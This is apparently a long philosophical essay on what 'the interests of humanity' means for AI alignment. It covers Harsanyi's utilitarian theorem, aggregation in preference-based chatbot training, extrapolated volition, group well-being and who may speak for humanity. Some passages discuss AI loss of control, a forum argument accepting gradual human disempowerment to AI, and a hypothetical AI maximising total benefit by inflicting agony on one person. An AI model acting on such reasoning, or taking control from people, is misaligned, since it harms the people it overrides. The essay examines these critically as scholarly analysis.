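John Harsanyi, whose imagined chooser had an equal chance of being anyone, gave a separate argument in 1955 that the social ranking must be based on a sum of individual utilities. The argument has three premises. The first is that each person's good follows expected utility theory, on which a gamble's value is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The second is that the social ranking follows the same theory. The third is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

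*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the reasoning with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility from an apple is *a*, and Bob's from a strawberry is *s*. On the social scale, bananas for both score 1 and coconuts for both score 0. We want to find *x*, the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

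Consider two ways of tossing a coin:

1. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry. On tails, both get coconuts.
2. On heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. On tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob gets a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two gambles are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. The first has a social value of x ÷ 2. The second has a social value of (w × a + v × s) ÷ 2, where w is the social value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v is the value of the reverse. So:

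x = w × a + v × s

The social value is a weighted sum of what the outcome is worth to Ann and to Bob. The same holds for any number of people. In the general form given by Mongin (1994), social utility is:

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here each person's utility has its own weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

The premises barely constrain the size of the weights. If w is 0.9 and v is 0.1, all three premises hold, but a full step up Ann's scale counts nine times as much as one up Bob's. To set the weights, someone has to judge how good it is for Ann to have the banana compared with Bob having it, which is the kind of question the sum was supposed to answer. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which contains the theorem, Harsanyi acknowledged that his postulates left the weights open to value judgements.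 Karni and Weymark (2024) explain that some economists instead infer from the weights how the person who makes the social ranking compares other people's utilities.

Karni and Weymark (2023) obtain equal weights by adding an axiom of impartiality. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two options, and nobody else cares, society should be indifferent. The principle is appealing, but it is a moral one, and it requires a way to measure strength. Their theory, relative utilitarianism, measures each person's preferences on a scale from their worst available option to their best. On this scale, a patient who will die unless regulators approve a drug has no more at stake than an investor who would lose a few dollars if they approved it.

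Egalitarians can object to an earlier step in the argument. With the first coin toss, Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while with the second, one of them is certain to get a coconut and the other something better. An egalitarian may prefer the first for that reason, and so deny that two gambles must be equally good overall just because they are equally good for each person. Another objection, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also report, is that even if the theorem is true, its numbers may not measure well-being. The numbers are derived from how people's prospects rank under risk, so it takes a further argument to show that a person with twice the utility is living twice as well.

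### Adding up the four policies

In the community of one owner, six workers and three retirees, total income in thousands of dollars is 100 under the status quo, 108 under policy A, 117 under B and 131 under C. By this measure A beats the status quo, although the six workers lose under A and only the owner gains. A would lose a vote against the status quo by six to one, with the retirees indifferent.

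Adding up incomes treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that each doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to their welfare. Policy A triples the owner's income and cuts each worker's by a fifth, so its effect, measured in doublings, is:

log₂(30 ÷ 10) + 6 × log₂(8 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.58 − 1.93 = −0.35

A is now worse than the status quo. It is also worse if we go back to counting dollars but give each worker more than about 1.7 times the owner's weight.

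The rules agree on most of the ranking, so choosing among them would not let an author produce whatever result they wanted. Policy C comes first whether we add up dollars, add up doublings, take majority votes or use Rawls's rule about the worst-off with its tie-breaker. B always comes second. The only difference is that A ranks above doing nothing under the dollar total and below it under the other rules.

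Policy A resembles the case in which AI enriches the top 0.01%. Sornette and colleagues thought the verdict on that case depended on which group's welfare we consider. But A fails three of these four rules, all of which count everyone. Anyone who defends A on behalf of the whole community has to explain why dollars are the right thing to add up.

### Aiming an AI at the result

Some writers want AI systems to work out the collective answer themselves. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed that such a system should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

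The extrapolation is meant to correct mistakes, such as believing the false rumour that leads a patient to refuse a vaccine. Because the proposal requires agreement, it is closer to a common interest than to a sum of interests. But this requirement doesn't settle what the system should do when idealised wishes still conflict. If it did nothing, the status quo would remain.

The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes filling the gap with a weighted sum. It says readers who want to add a term for equality should probably give up the idea, because Harsanyi's axioms are "extremely rudimentary" and more trustworthy than their intuitions. But the two coin tosses show that accepting the axioms already means taking a position on equality.

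Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection, raises doubts about the extrapolation. He imagines humans who faithfully serve ants and try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at near light speed so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, but its members disagree and cannot ask the ants. Conitzer suspects that such questions may not be meaningful. If a superintelligent AI were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, the same might be true of questions about our own extrapolated wishes.

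He accepts that many people who work on alignment may have a smaller gap in mind. Extrapolation is more reliable when the gap is small. We can predict fairly well what the patient will want after learning that the rumour is false, and the patient can then tell us whether we were right.

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) define the "will of humanity" as every person's considered preferences over all possible futures, and they represent it as a table with a row for each person. They want a trusted public estimate of this table for governments, companies and powerful AI systems to use as their target. A local government would use only the rows of the people it affects. The researchers argue that any other target risks suppressing humanity's ability to choose its own future.

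Konya and colleagues acknowledge that getting from the table to a decision requires an aggregation function, and they take no firm position on which one is right. In the community of ten, if policy A and the status quo were the only options, the same table would lead to policy A under one function and to the status quo under another. Whoever picks the function for humanity would therefore be making part of humanity's choice.

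AI companies already apply rules of this kind when they train chatbots. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that the program scores highly. When people disagree, the method has to combine their preferences, even if nobody has deliberately chosen a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, showed that the usual procedure in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking.

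An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the Borda count breaks Arrow's independence condition. Three voters rank four options, which get from four points for first place down to one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves B to the bottom, A wins by 10 points to 9, even though no voter has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. A dishonest voter could therefore make A win by ranking B last. Similarly, which of two answers a chatbot learns to favour can depend on which other answers people were comparing.

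Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should deliberately choose these rules, whom they ask, and what form the answers take. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang later found in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) that standard training methods can, in the worst cases, leave users far less satisfied on average than the best available model would. An alternative method, which treats training as a game between competing models, kept this shortfall within a fixed bound.

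Gabriel contrasts this kind of continuous aggregation with a democratic approach, in which people choose principles for AI through voting and discussion. In one small version of this in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed about most of the statements, though the analysis found two distinct groups of opinion. Anthropic left out statements that had too little support or that divided the groups, including one that put individual liberty and personal responsibility above collective welfare. The resulting rules overlapped by roughly half with those the company had written itself.

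OpenAI published the results of a more international exercise in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers to contentious questions and compared their views with the document that describes how its models should behave. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they disagreed.

These results suggest that people agree more about how a chatbot should talk to them than we might expect from the history of wars and colonialism. They are weaker evidence that people would agree on the choice between a pause, licences and open development, where the stakes are higher and some people would lose a great deal. A thousand participants may also include nobody from a small group that a rule would harm.

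### What a total can do to one person

Even a perfect count of everyone's interests could produce a result that is terrible for someone. Sen gives the example of a person who, because of a disability, gets less welfare than others from the same income. Suppose this person and another have $30,000 to share, and each doubling of income adds one unit to the disabled person's welfare but two units to the other's. The split with the highest total welfare gives $20,000 to the other person and $10,000 to the disabled person, who then has less money as well as less benefit from each increase.

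The larger the population, the greater the harm to one person that maximising total benefit can justify. If an AI could give each of eight billion people a benefit of 0.001 units, the total gain would be eight million units. An AI that maximised the total would do this even if it had to impose a loss of a million units on one person, which might mean years of agony. By the AI's rule, this would serve humanity's aggregate interest, but the victim would have no reason to find that justification persuasive.

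Many moral theories use rights to block such trades, but Gabriel points out that rights may be hard to build into AI. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories based on maximising a total, but it is less clear how to make such a system keep within firm limits on what it may do to a person. Developers may therefore find it easier to implement a sum of everyone's interests than the rights that would make maximising that sum acceptable.

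One compromise is to rule out any policy that leaves someone below a minimum level of health and safety, then choose among the rest by adding up interests. If the minimum in the community of ten were an income of $9,000, this would rule out policy A. But sometimes no policy keeps everyone above the minimum, as with the two households that share a well. The minimum also has to allow for some risk. A rule against exposing anyone to any chance of death would forbid ambulances, and it would forbid launching superintelligence at any date in the earlier example.

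## Humanity as a single subject with interests

Any way of adding up people's interests involves weighing one person's loss against another's gain. The unitary reading of "human interests" seems to avoid this because it treats humanity as a single subject with interests of its own. A policy would then benefit humanity as a night's sleep benefits a person, with no question of which cells gained at the expense of others.

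The idea that a group can be a single subject with interests has a bad reputation. Twentieth-century dictators told people to sacrifice themselves for the nation or the race, and many philosophers reacted by denying that groups are anything more than their members. Philosophers now commonly accept that a company or a state can have aims and act on them, so it is reasonable to ask whether humanity can too.

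### What makes a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set three conditions for being an agent of any kind. An agent has states that represent how things are, as beliefs do in people, and states that motivate it, as desires do. It can also process both and act on them, so that it tends to change whatever doesn't match its aims. Their simplest example is a small robot that finds fallen cylinders on a table and sets them upright. A company can meet the same conditions through its accounts, budget and staff.

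A group can't always get consistent attitudes by polling its members on each question. Suppose the three directors of an AI company agree to release a new system only if it is both safe and useful.

| | Is it safe? | Is it useful? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but separate majorities hold that the system is safe, that it is useful, and that the company should not release it. The board needs a procedure for cases like this. It could vote only on safety and usefulness and let those results determine whether to release the system, but it would then release a system that two of its three directors wanted to hold back. List and Pettit use examples like this to argue that a group agent's attitudes are not simply those of most of its members,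 which is one reason they consider such agents real.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A controller must be able to choose and revise goals, sense what is happening, decide and intervene, and must have enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The aims of its parts must also fit the aims of the whole. According to the paper, humanity "has no defined locus of authority", no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its apparent goals emerge from billions of people and institutions influencing one another through markets and culture.

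Humanity has no settled way to decide who would answer a message from another planet. In 1989, astronomers who search for alien signals adopted a protocol under which nobody should reply before international consultations. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022), in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*, point out that the protocol is not binding and that hardly anything restricts private transmissions. Anyone with a large enough transmitter could therefore reply in humanity's name.

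Chin and colleagues also mention some counterevidence. The United Nations arguably acted on behalf of humanity when it set goals for global development, and a large share of the world's states agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. But the agents in these cases were states, and the United Nations is an organisation of states. States can act for humanity without humanity itself acting, just as a parent can buy shoes for a baby without the baby doing anything. The Kyoto arrangement was also loose, since the United States never ratified the treaty and Canada later withdrew from it.

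Humanity could become more like an agent if states set up a world government, but it isn't obvious that people would be better off. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has been resilient because its many parts fail for unrelated reasons. If humanity made every decision through one procedure, it would make its mistakes everywhere at once. Chin and colleagues worry that AI is already eroding that resilience, and cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to large language models in late 2025.

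### Whether a group can have interests without being an agent

A newborn baby can't carry out a plan but certainly has interests, so humanity might have some as well. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, describes four views a person could take of how well a group is doing:

- Groups have no well-being, and talk about it is shorthand for how the members are doing.
- A group's well-being is a mathematical function of its members' well-being, such as the average.
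- A group's well-being has nothing directly to do with its members' well-being. A company might do well simply by making money, however miserable its staff are.
- A group's well-being depends partly on its members' well-being and partly on something else, such as success in its mission.

If a group's well-being is only a function of its members' well-being, humanity has only an aggregate interest. Humanity can have a unitary interest only if one of the last two views is correct. On both views, a group can do badly even though every member is doing well.

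Wiland thinks different views of group well-being may be right for different groups. He finds it plausible that a group of people waiting for a Walmart to open has no well-being at all, though each person in it could be better or worse off. He suggests the same may be true of any group that is merely a population. Humanity is more than a mere population, since people trade, share knowledge and inherit one another's institutions, but it has no agreed mission whose success could count as humanity doing well.

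Wiland also asks whether people can be better off simply because their group is. In American college cross-country running, a team's score depends on its five fastest runners. Suppose Arkansas beats Brigham Young University, and the sixth-fastest runners on the two teams finish in the same time. Both grew up wanting Arkansas to win and are equally pleased that it did. He finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner still gains something the other doesn't, because her team won. Some readers will disagree. The example is also hard to adapt to humanity, because it compares a member of a group with an outsider who has the same feelings, and no human being is outside humanity.

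The effect would in any case be tiny in such a large group. Wiland imagines a university department with five members, where half of the department's well-being depends on its members' well-being. When one member's well-being rises from 50 to 60, the department's rises from 500 to 510, which benefits the member by about another 0.1. If half of humanity's well-being depended equally on eight billion people, the same gain for one person would raise humanity's by one part in 80 billion. Wiland thinks this two-way dependence is most likely in groups that exist to look after their members and with which the members identify, such as families and unions. Humanity doesn't exist for a purpose, and people differ in how much they identify with it.

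A more basic objection is that well-being may require consciousness. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, assume that organisations have no welfare, because there is nothing it is like to be Standard Oil. On this view, the oil company had no interest in its own survival, and breaking it up was nothing like killing its founder, John D. Rockefeller. Rei Takahashi replies in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* that the requirement, as philosophers usually state it, faces a counterexample. A weaker version could keep a close connection between well-being and consciousness and still allow groups to have well-being. Even if Takahashi is right, someone would still have to say what humanity's well-being consists in.

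People feel they owe things to organisations, which may seem odd if organisations have no welfare. Lovett and Riedener imagine a successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage that now needs money. The staff who raised him may have left long ago, yet he seems to owe something to the orphanage and not just to them. Lovett and Riedener argue that he owes it to the current staff to help their shared work succeed, because people have an interest in doing things well together, so long as they take part willingly.

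They think this interest is weaker in loose associations, such as anime fans, which are barely agents, if at all. Humanity is an even looser association, but people also take part in thousands of laboratories, orchestras and town councils. If AI systems ran all of these alone, people would lose something even if the results were better.

### Survival as the best candidate

If humanity has an interest of its own, it is most likely an interest in continuing to exist. Everyone now alive will die whether or not humanity goes on, so humanity's survival seems to involve more than the survival of particular people.

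In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean other people's lives after our own deaths. He asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives, but that thirty days after their death a catastrophe will destroy the earth and everyone on it. He expects that many things people now do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or having children, would then seem much less worth doing.

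Readers might dread this catastrophe only because it would kill people they love. Scheffler therefore also discusses the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but there will be no new people. In the novel, people lose interest even in food, sex and nature, and Scheffler thinks something similar would happen in reality. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare conclude that people are less egoistic than they think, because they value their activities as part of something larger than themselves. Scheffler says that, in some respects, the existence of people not yet born matters more to us than our own survival, since we mostly carry on despite knowing that we and everyone we love will die.

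This is a conjecture about how people would react, and a novel can't confirm it. Cancer research would lose most of its point in an infertile world, but chess and music might not, and people could turn to activities that don't need successors. Still, the conjecture is believable. *Death and the Afterlife*, Mark Johnston's review of the book in Boston Review, treats such demoralisation as understandable and as separate from how people feel about their own deaths. If Scheffler is right, most people now alive would live worse lives without the prospect of successors. As individuals, they would then have an interest in humanity's survival, whether or not humanity itself had such an interest.

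Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we should keep humanity going because it has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful to someone. He contrasts this with the view that we should preserve humanity so that as many happy people as possible will live. On that view, other things equal, a future in which trillions of people lived at the same time and then died out would be as good as one in which the same number lived over a much longer period. Frick thinks we should cherish and protect things that have final value, which doesn't require wanting more of them. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza can want it to last without wanting a second one.

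The Sphinx example comes from *'Humanity'*, where Finneron-Burns thinks the comparison breaks down because people die. She thinks a forest is a better comparison, since it lasts only if new trees replace the old. A person could respect every individual human being and still let the species end by having no children, so Frick's argument works only if humanity itself is valuable. She then asks what "humanity" means, and imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason and a world in which every life is wretched. *Homo sapiens* survives in both cases, but hardly anyone who wants to prevent extinction would be satisfied with either.

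Frick would probably agree. In passages that Finneron-Burns quotes, he says that humanity should survive "in a flourishing state" and that what makes it special is capacities such as language, moral reasoning and art. But Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity consists of such capacities, it could in principle continue without any humans. Frick's argument may then give people less reason to protect their own species than it first appears to.

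### An interest of humanity, an interest in humanity, and its value

Visitors have an interest in the Sphinx, and it may be valuable for its own sake, but nothing is good or bad *for* the Sphinx, because it is a block of limestone. Similarly, people can have an interest in humanity's survival, and that survival can have value, without humanity itself having an interest in it.

If everyone now alive freely chose to have no children and, contrary to what Scheffler expects, lived happily to the end, nobody's life would go worse. Frick could still say that the world had lost something valuable. Someone who believed that humanity has a unitary interest would have to add that the choice harmed humanity itself, although every human being was content with it. It is hard to see what would make this further claim true.

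The further claim that humanity is a single subject can also do harm, because it makes sacrificing some people for others look like ordinary prudence. A woman who gives up holidays to save for her old age gets the benefit herself, but when a government impoverishes one generation to make later ones safer, one group bears the loss and another benefits. On Frick's view, the value of humanity is instead one consideration to weigh against the claims of the people who would bear the loss.

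People can also disagree about the value of humanity without disagreeing about anyone's interests. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* discusses the argument that human extinction might be morally desirable because people treat animals so badly. Someone could accept that argument and still agree with Scheffler about how much people need successors.

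### The comparison with the aristocracy

If humanity has no interests apart from people's, then losing power is bad for humanity only if it is bad for people. A commenter on an online forum uses this point against the worry about gradual disempowerment. The commenter expects humans to lose most of their relative influence to AI, even if the change is peaceful and governments regulate AI strictly, but doesn't think this has to be bad. They compare humanity to the eighteenth-century aristocracy. Aristocrats could in theory have held back the Industrial Revolution and kept their position for a few more decades, but they were individuals, not a class with one coherent interest. Many gained from reform, and some became industrialists. The commenter thinks most people will likewise gain from AI as individuals, and may come to see some AI systems as people too.

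An aristocracy's share of power can shrink while many aristocrats become richer, healthier and freer. Aristocrats may even support giving up their class's privileges, as on the night of 4 August 1789, when the Vicomte de Noailles proposed that the French National Assembly abolish feudal dues and other nobles supported him. Similarly, if people's share of economic power fell from 100% to 10% but everyone lived longer and kept the freedoms they care about, it would be strange to insist that humanity had suffered a loss that no human being felt.

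The comparison is less helpful if everyone loses. An aristocrat could leave the aristocracy by going into business, but people can't stop being human unless uploading themselves to computers, as the commenter suggests, proves possible. British aristocrats who lost their privileges kept their property and the protection of the law, whereas Noailles fled France in 1792 and his wife was guillotined two years later. If AI systems took control and stopped protecting people, everyone could be worse off than under an alternative that kept those protections. People would share an interest in avoiding this, so they could object to it without believing that humanity is a single subject.

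The comment also moves too quickly from what benefits each individual to what benefits them all. Imagine 100 people who each decide whether to let AI systems run their affairs. Anyone who does so gains $3,000 a year. But it also makes people in general a little easier to ignore, which costs each of the 100 people, including the one who did it, $100 a year. Whatever the others do, each person is $2,900 better off handing over. If they all do, the result for each is:

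$3,000 − 100 × $100 = −$7,000

All 100 would be better off with an enforceable limit than without one. This is Olson's problem again, and it can arise even when every step towards disempowerment is voluntary and profitable.

In a related comment, a forum writer distinguishes all existing humans from the human species, which includes all its potential descendants, and reports much more loyalty to the existing humans. The writer also argues that anyone willing to include potential future beings in their coalition has stronger practical reasons to include future AI systems than biological descendants, because the AI systems will probably be more powerful.

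The distinction is useful because "good for humanity" can mean good for people alive now or can include future people as well, and Bostrom's calculations showed how much the best launch date depends on which is meant. But including future people doesn't turn the species into a subject, because any who come to exist will be individuals who can fall ill or lose their freedom like anyone else. Power also has little to do with whose interests matter. Someone's power may be a reason to bargain with them, but a baby has many interests despite having no bargaining power.

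### Goods that people can only have together

Some goods seem to be shared between people, rather than belonging to each person separately or to a single larger subject. Two friends can enjoy a conversation that neither could have alone, but the pair is not a third being that also enjoys it. Philosophers and theologians who write about the "common good" have often meant goods of this kind.

Aristotle thought that cities arise so that people can stay alive but continue so that they can live well, which includes friendship and reasoning together about justice. He called a constitution correct if its rulers aimed at the common interest and deviant if they aimed at their own. Virginia Held treated his theory as unitary, but Aristotle didn't want the city to become like one person. In the *Politics* he complains that Plato's ideal city is too unified, and compares this to reducing a harmony to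 a single note. He also excluded women and slaves from citizenship, a serious fault that shows how a common good may include only the people a community admits.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, defined law as an ordinance of reason for the common good. He often ranked the good of the community above that of one member, but he denied that people belong to the political community in everything they are and have. In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener argues that Aquinas's core assumptions support reducing the risk of human extinction. Christians can therefore agree with secular campaigners that reducing this risk is very important, though for different reasons.

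Catholic teaching has since extended the idea to all of humanity. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council described the common good as the social conditions that help groups and their members reach fulfilment, and said that it increasingly involved duties to the whole human race. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On the Council's definition, the common good is good for persons and the groups they form, so it doesn't require humanity to be a subject with a welfare of its own. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* defends a similar position about animals, counting a species' social organisation as part of its group well-being insofar as it supports the welfare of individual animals.

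This tradition draws attention to goods that people can only have together, which a person-by-person audit could miss. Suppose AI systems gave each citizen a private news service better than any newspaper. Everyone might be better informed, but if no two people had read the same thing, they could find it harder to argue about politics together. Each citizen would have lost something that no improvement in their own service could replace. Peace is probably the clearest worldwide example of such a good, because no country can be at peace on its own, even if it disarms.

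People still have to decide which shared goods to protect and what to give up for them. Aquinas thought that making law for the common good belonged to the whole people or to someone responsible for them. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), Pope John XXIII concluded that humanity's common good required a worldwide public authority, which countries should set up by consent. Countries have not set one up, and the companies, governments and campaigners who now claim to act for humanity have no mandate from most people.

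## Who may speak for humanity

Nobody needs a mandate to say something true about other people's interests. A doctor can say that smoking is harming a stranger, even if the stranger never asked for an opinion. Making decisions on humanity's behalf takes more than being right, though. Even a statement about people's interests invites suspicion when the speaker would profit from being believed. Arthur Bentley suspected that people who speak for a whole society are usually presenting their own group's demand.

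### A class, a state and a kind of person

In *The German Ideology*, written in 1845–46, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels argued that each class that replaces another in power has "to represent its interest as the common interest of all the members of society". They thought a new ruling class mostly believes this claim, and that the claim is partly true at first, because other classes also gain when the old rulers fall. French peasants, for example, benefited from the end of feudal dues. The claim becomes false later, as the new rulers' interests diverge from everyone else's. Marx and Engels expected workers to present their interest as the general one too, but they thought a workers' victory would end class rule, after which no group would need to make such a claim.

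Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist, was more worried about war. Kumankov (2015) quotes his remark that humanity "has no enemy, at least not on this planet". A state that claims to fight for humanity is therefore still fighting another state, and has taken for itself a word that covers both sides. Adapting a saying of the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, Schmitt said that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". He thought such claims made wars crueller, since soldiers may feel they owe no restraint to an enemy of humanity.

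Schmitt's career counts against part of this argument. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* records his "active involvement with National Socialism". The Nazis fought openly for a nation and a race, and were crueller than most governments that have claimed to fight for humanity, so giving up the word "humanity" evidently doesn't make states more restrained.

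Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and theorist, argued in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003) that Europeans since the Renaissance have mistaken one kind of person, whom she calls "Man", for the human being in general. They first pictured him as a rational citizen and later as a successful breadwinner, and people who don't resemble him, such as the colonised and the jobless poor, seem like defective humans. Her earlier open letter *No Humans Involved* (1994) takes its title from a label that, according to press reports, Los Angeles officials had used for cases involving young, jobless Black men.

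On Wynter's account, people can misrepresent humanity without lying or even profiting from it. A committee could sincerely try to list what humans need and end up describing its own members. Kate Soper makes a similar complaint about lists of needs. To check for this, we would have to ask whose life served as the model. Marx and Engels give us a reason to ask who gains from a policy, and Schmitt gives us a reason to ask whom the speaker is fighting.

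### Whether humanity caused climate change

Historians have long argued about one such claim. In *The Climate of History* (2009), Dipesh Chakrabarty argued that a history of capitalism can't fully explain the Anthropocene, a name for the period in which human activity has become a major influence on the whole planet. He argued that historians also need to think of humans as a species. People changed the climate without meaning to, and the change threatens conditions on which all human life depends. He admitted that nobody experiences being a species, but he thought a shared sense of catastrophe could connect people who have no common identity. He wrote that this crisis has "no lifeboats" for the rich.

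Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg replied in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) that the human species had never decided to burn coal. The owners of British mills installed steam engines, and most people in the world had no say in it. By their figures, the rich capitalist countries had 18.8% of the world's population in 2008 but had produced 72.7% of the carbon dioxide emitted since 1850. Relative to population, that is far more than everybody else:

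(72.7 ÷ 18.8) ÷ (27.3 ÷ 81.2) ≈ 11.5 times as much

They also rejected the claim that there are no lifeboats, pointing to how differently black and white neighbourhoods in New Orleans fared after Hurricane Katrina.

Chakrabarty answered in *Climate and Capital* (2014) by imagining a world that had the same number of people and the same cheap fossil energy, but had shared its wealth equally. That world would be fairer but probably also hotter, because many more people could afford cars and meat. Malm and Hornborg could reply that a fairer society might never have come to depend on fossil fuels.

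Malm and Hornborg have the better case about responsibility. Humanity caused climate change only in the sense that a village burned down a barn when two of its residents did it. This matters when deciding who should pay. If everyone is equally to blame, a levy of $100 per person seems fair, even though it would charge a farmer in Burundi as much as an airline executive.

But who caused a harm is a separate question from who has an interest in stopping it. The farmer in Burundi emitted almost nothing and may have more at stake in the climate than the executive does. Everyone has an interest in a climate that people can live in, even if only some people damaged it. But, as with the lifeboats, people who can buy their way out of the worst effects may lose from a strict climate policy, just as the factory owner may lose from a law against pollution.

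### What misuse proves

A claim about humanity that suits the speaker needs checking, but it may still be true. A soap manufacturer profits from telling people that handwashing prevents disease, which is true. Malm and Hornborg checked such a claim the right way, by looking at the people whom "humanity" was supposed to cover.

Critics who show that a claim about everyone is false often seem to rely on another claim about everyone that is true. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked an audience in Rochester, New York, what the Fourth of July meant to a slave. The founders had declared all men equal while many of them owned slaves. Douglass still called the principles of the Declaration of Independence "saving principles" and attacked Americans for failing to live by them.

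A critic doesn't have to follow Douglass. Bentley could have identified people whom claims to speak for humanity leave out without believing that anything is good for everyone. But a critic who says that it is *wrong* to leave someone out needs a standard that applies both to that person and to the people who ignored them. Schmitt also needs one when he complains that wars fought in the name of humanity are especially inhuman. Wynter openly accepts this need, since she contrasts the well-being of "Man" with that of the whole human species and wants people to pursue the well-being of the species.

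The standard can be quite minimal. Someone who believes that every person counts equally can condemn slavery on that basis and still doubt that any AI policy would be better for everybody. So the critics do presuppose something universal, but it is closer to a moral principle than to a common interest.

### What everyone affected could accept

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed a way to tell real general interests from false ones. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) he called interests "generalisable" if the people affected could agree on them in a discussion free of coercion and deception. In such a discussion, anyone affected may take part, question any statement and say what they need, and nobody may win by threats or bribes. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983) he restated the test as the principle that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept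 its likely consequences for each person's interests, and would prefer them to those of the known alternatives. Like Brian Barry, Habermas asks people to judge a policy by comparison.

Many interests will fail this test, and Habermas thought people should then look for a compromise, which is fair only if the parties have roughly equal power. He objected to passing off a bargain between the strong and the weak as the general interest. His test also reveals interests that nobody has organised to defend. The city residents who would not lobby for safe water, for the reasons Olson gave, would only have to speak in an open discussion. The firm that opposed the safeguard could ask for compensation, and the residents could afford to pay it. But the firm could hardly expect them to accept dirty water because it raised the firm's profits.

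The obvious objection is that no such discussion takes place. Eight billion people can't meet, and babies and people not yet born can't argue. Anyone who reports what all of them would accept is guessing, and may guess in their own favour, which is the suspicion the test was supposed to remove. This objection is hard for Habermas to dismiss, because he insisted that people actually hold the discussion. He criticised John Rawls for supposing that one philosopher could work out alone what everyone would choose. The political theorist Iris Marion Young added that even an open meeting favours people who are used to arguing calmly and in general terms.

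The test is more useful for rejecting claims than for confirming them. If a policy leaves one district without safe water, and its supporters can't think of any reason the residents might accept, they can see the problem without assembling anybody. Institutions can also give outsiders some of the powers they would have in Habermas's discussion. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* takes this approach, examining how people outside an AI company who depend on its products, or are affected by them, could challenge the company's decisions.

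### What OpenAI has promised humanity

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all promise to benefit humanity. People who speak for humanity might want to challenge those claims. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual legal structures meant to protect their missions.

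OpenAI's promises are the most detailed. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. OpenAI also promises to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

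"Benefits all of humanity" sounds like a claim about a common interest, but OpenAI doesn't specify what alternative the benefit is measured against. A radiologist who loses her job to AGI but gets cheaper medicines might be worse off than if nobody had built it, and better off than if a reckless company had. A company that expects its rivals to build AGI anyway will naturally make the second comparison, which makes almost any careful project look good.

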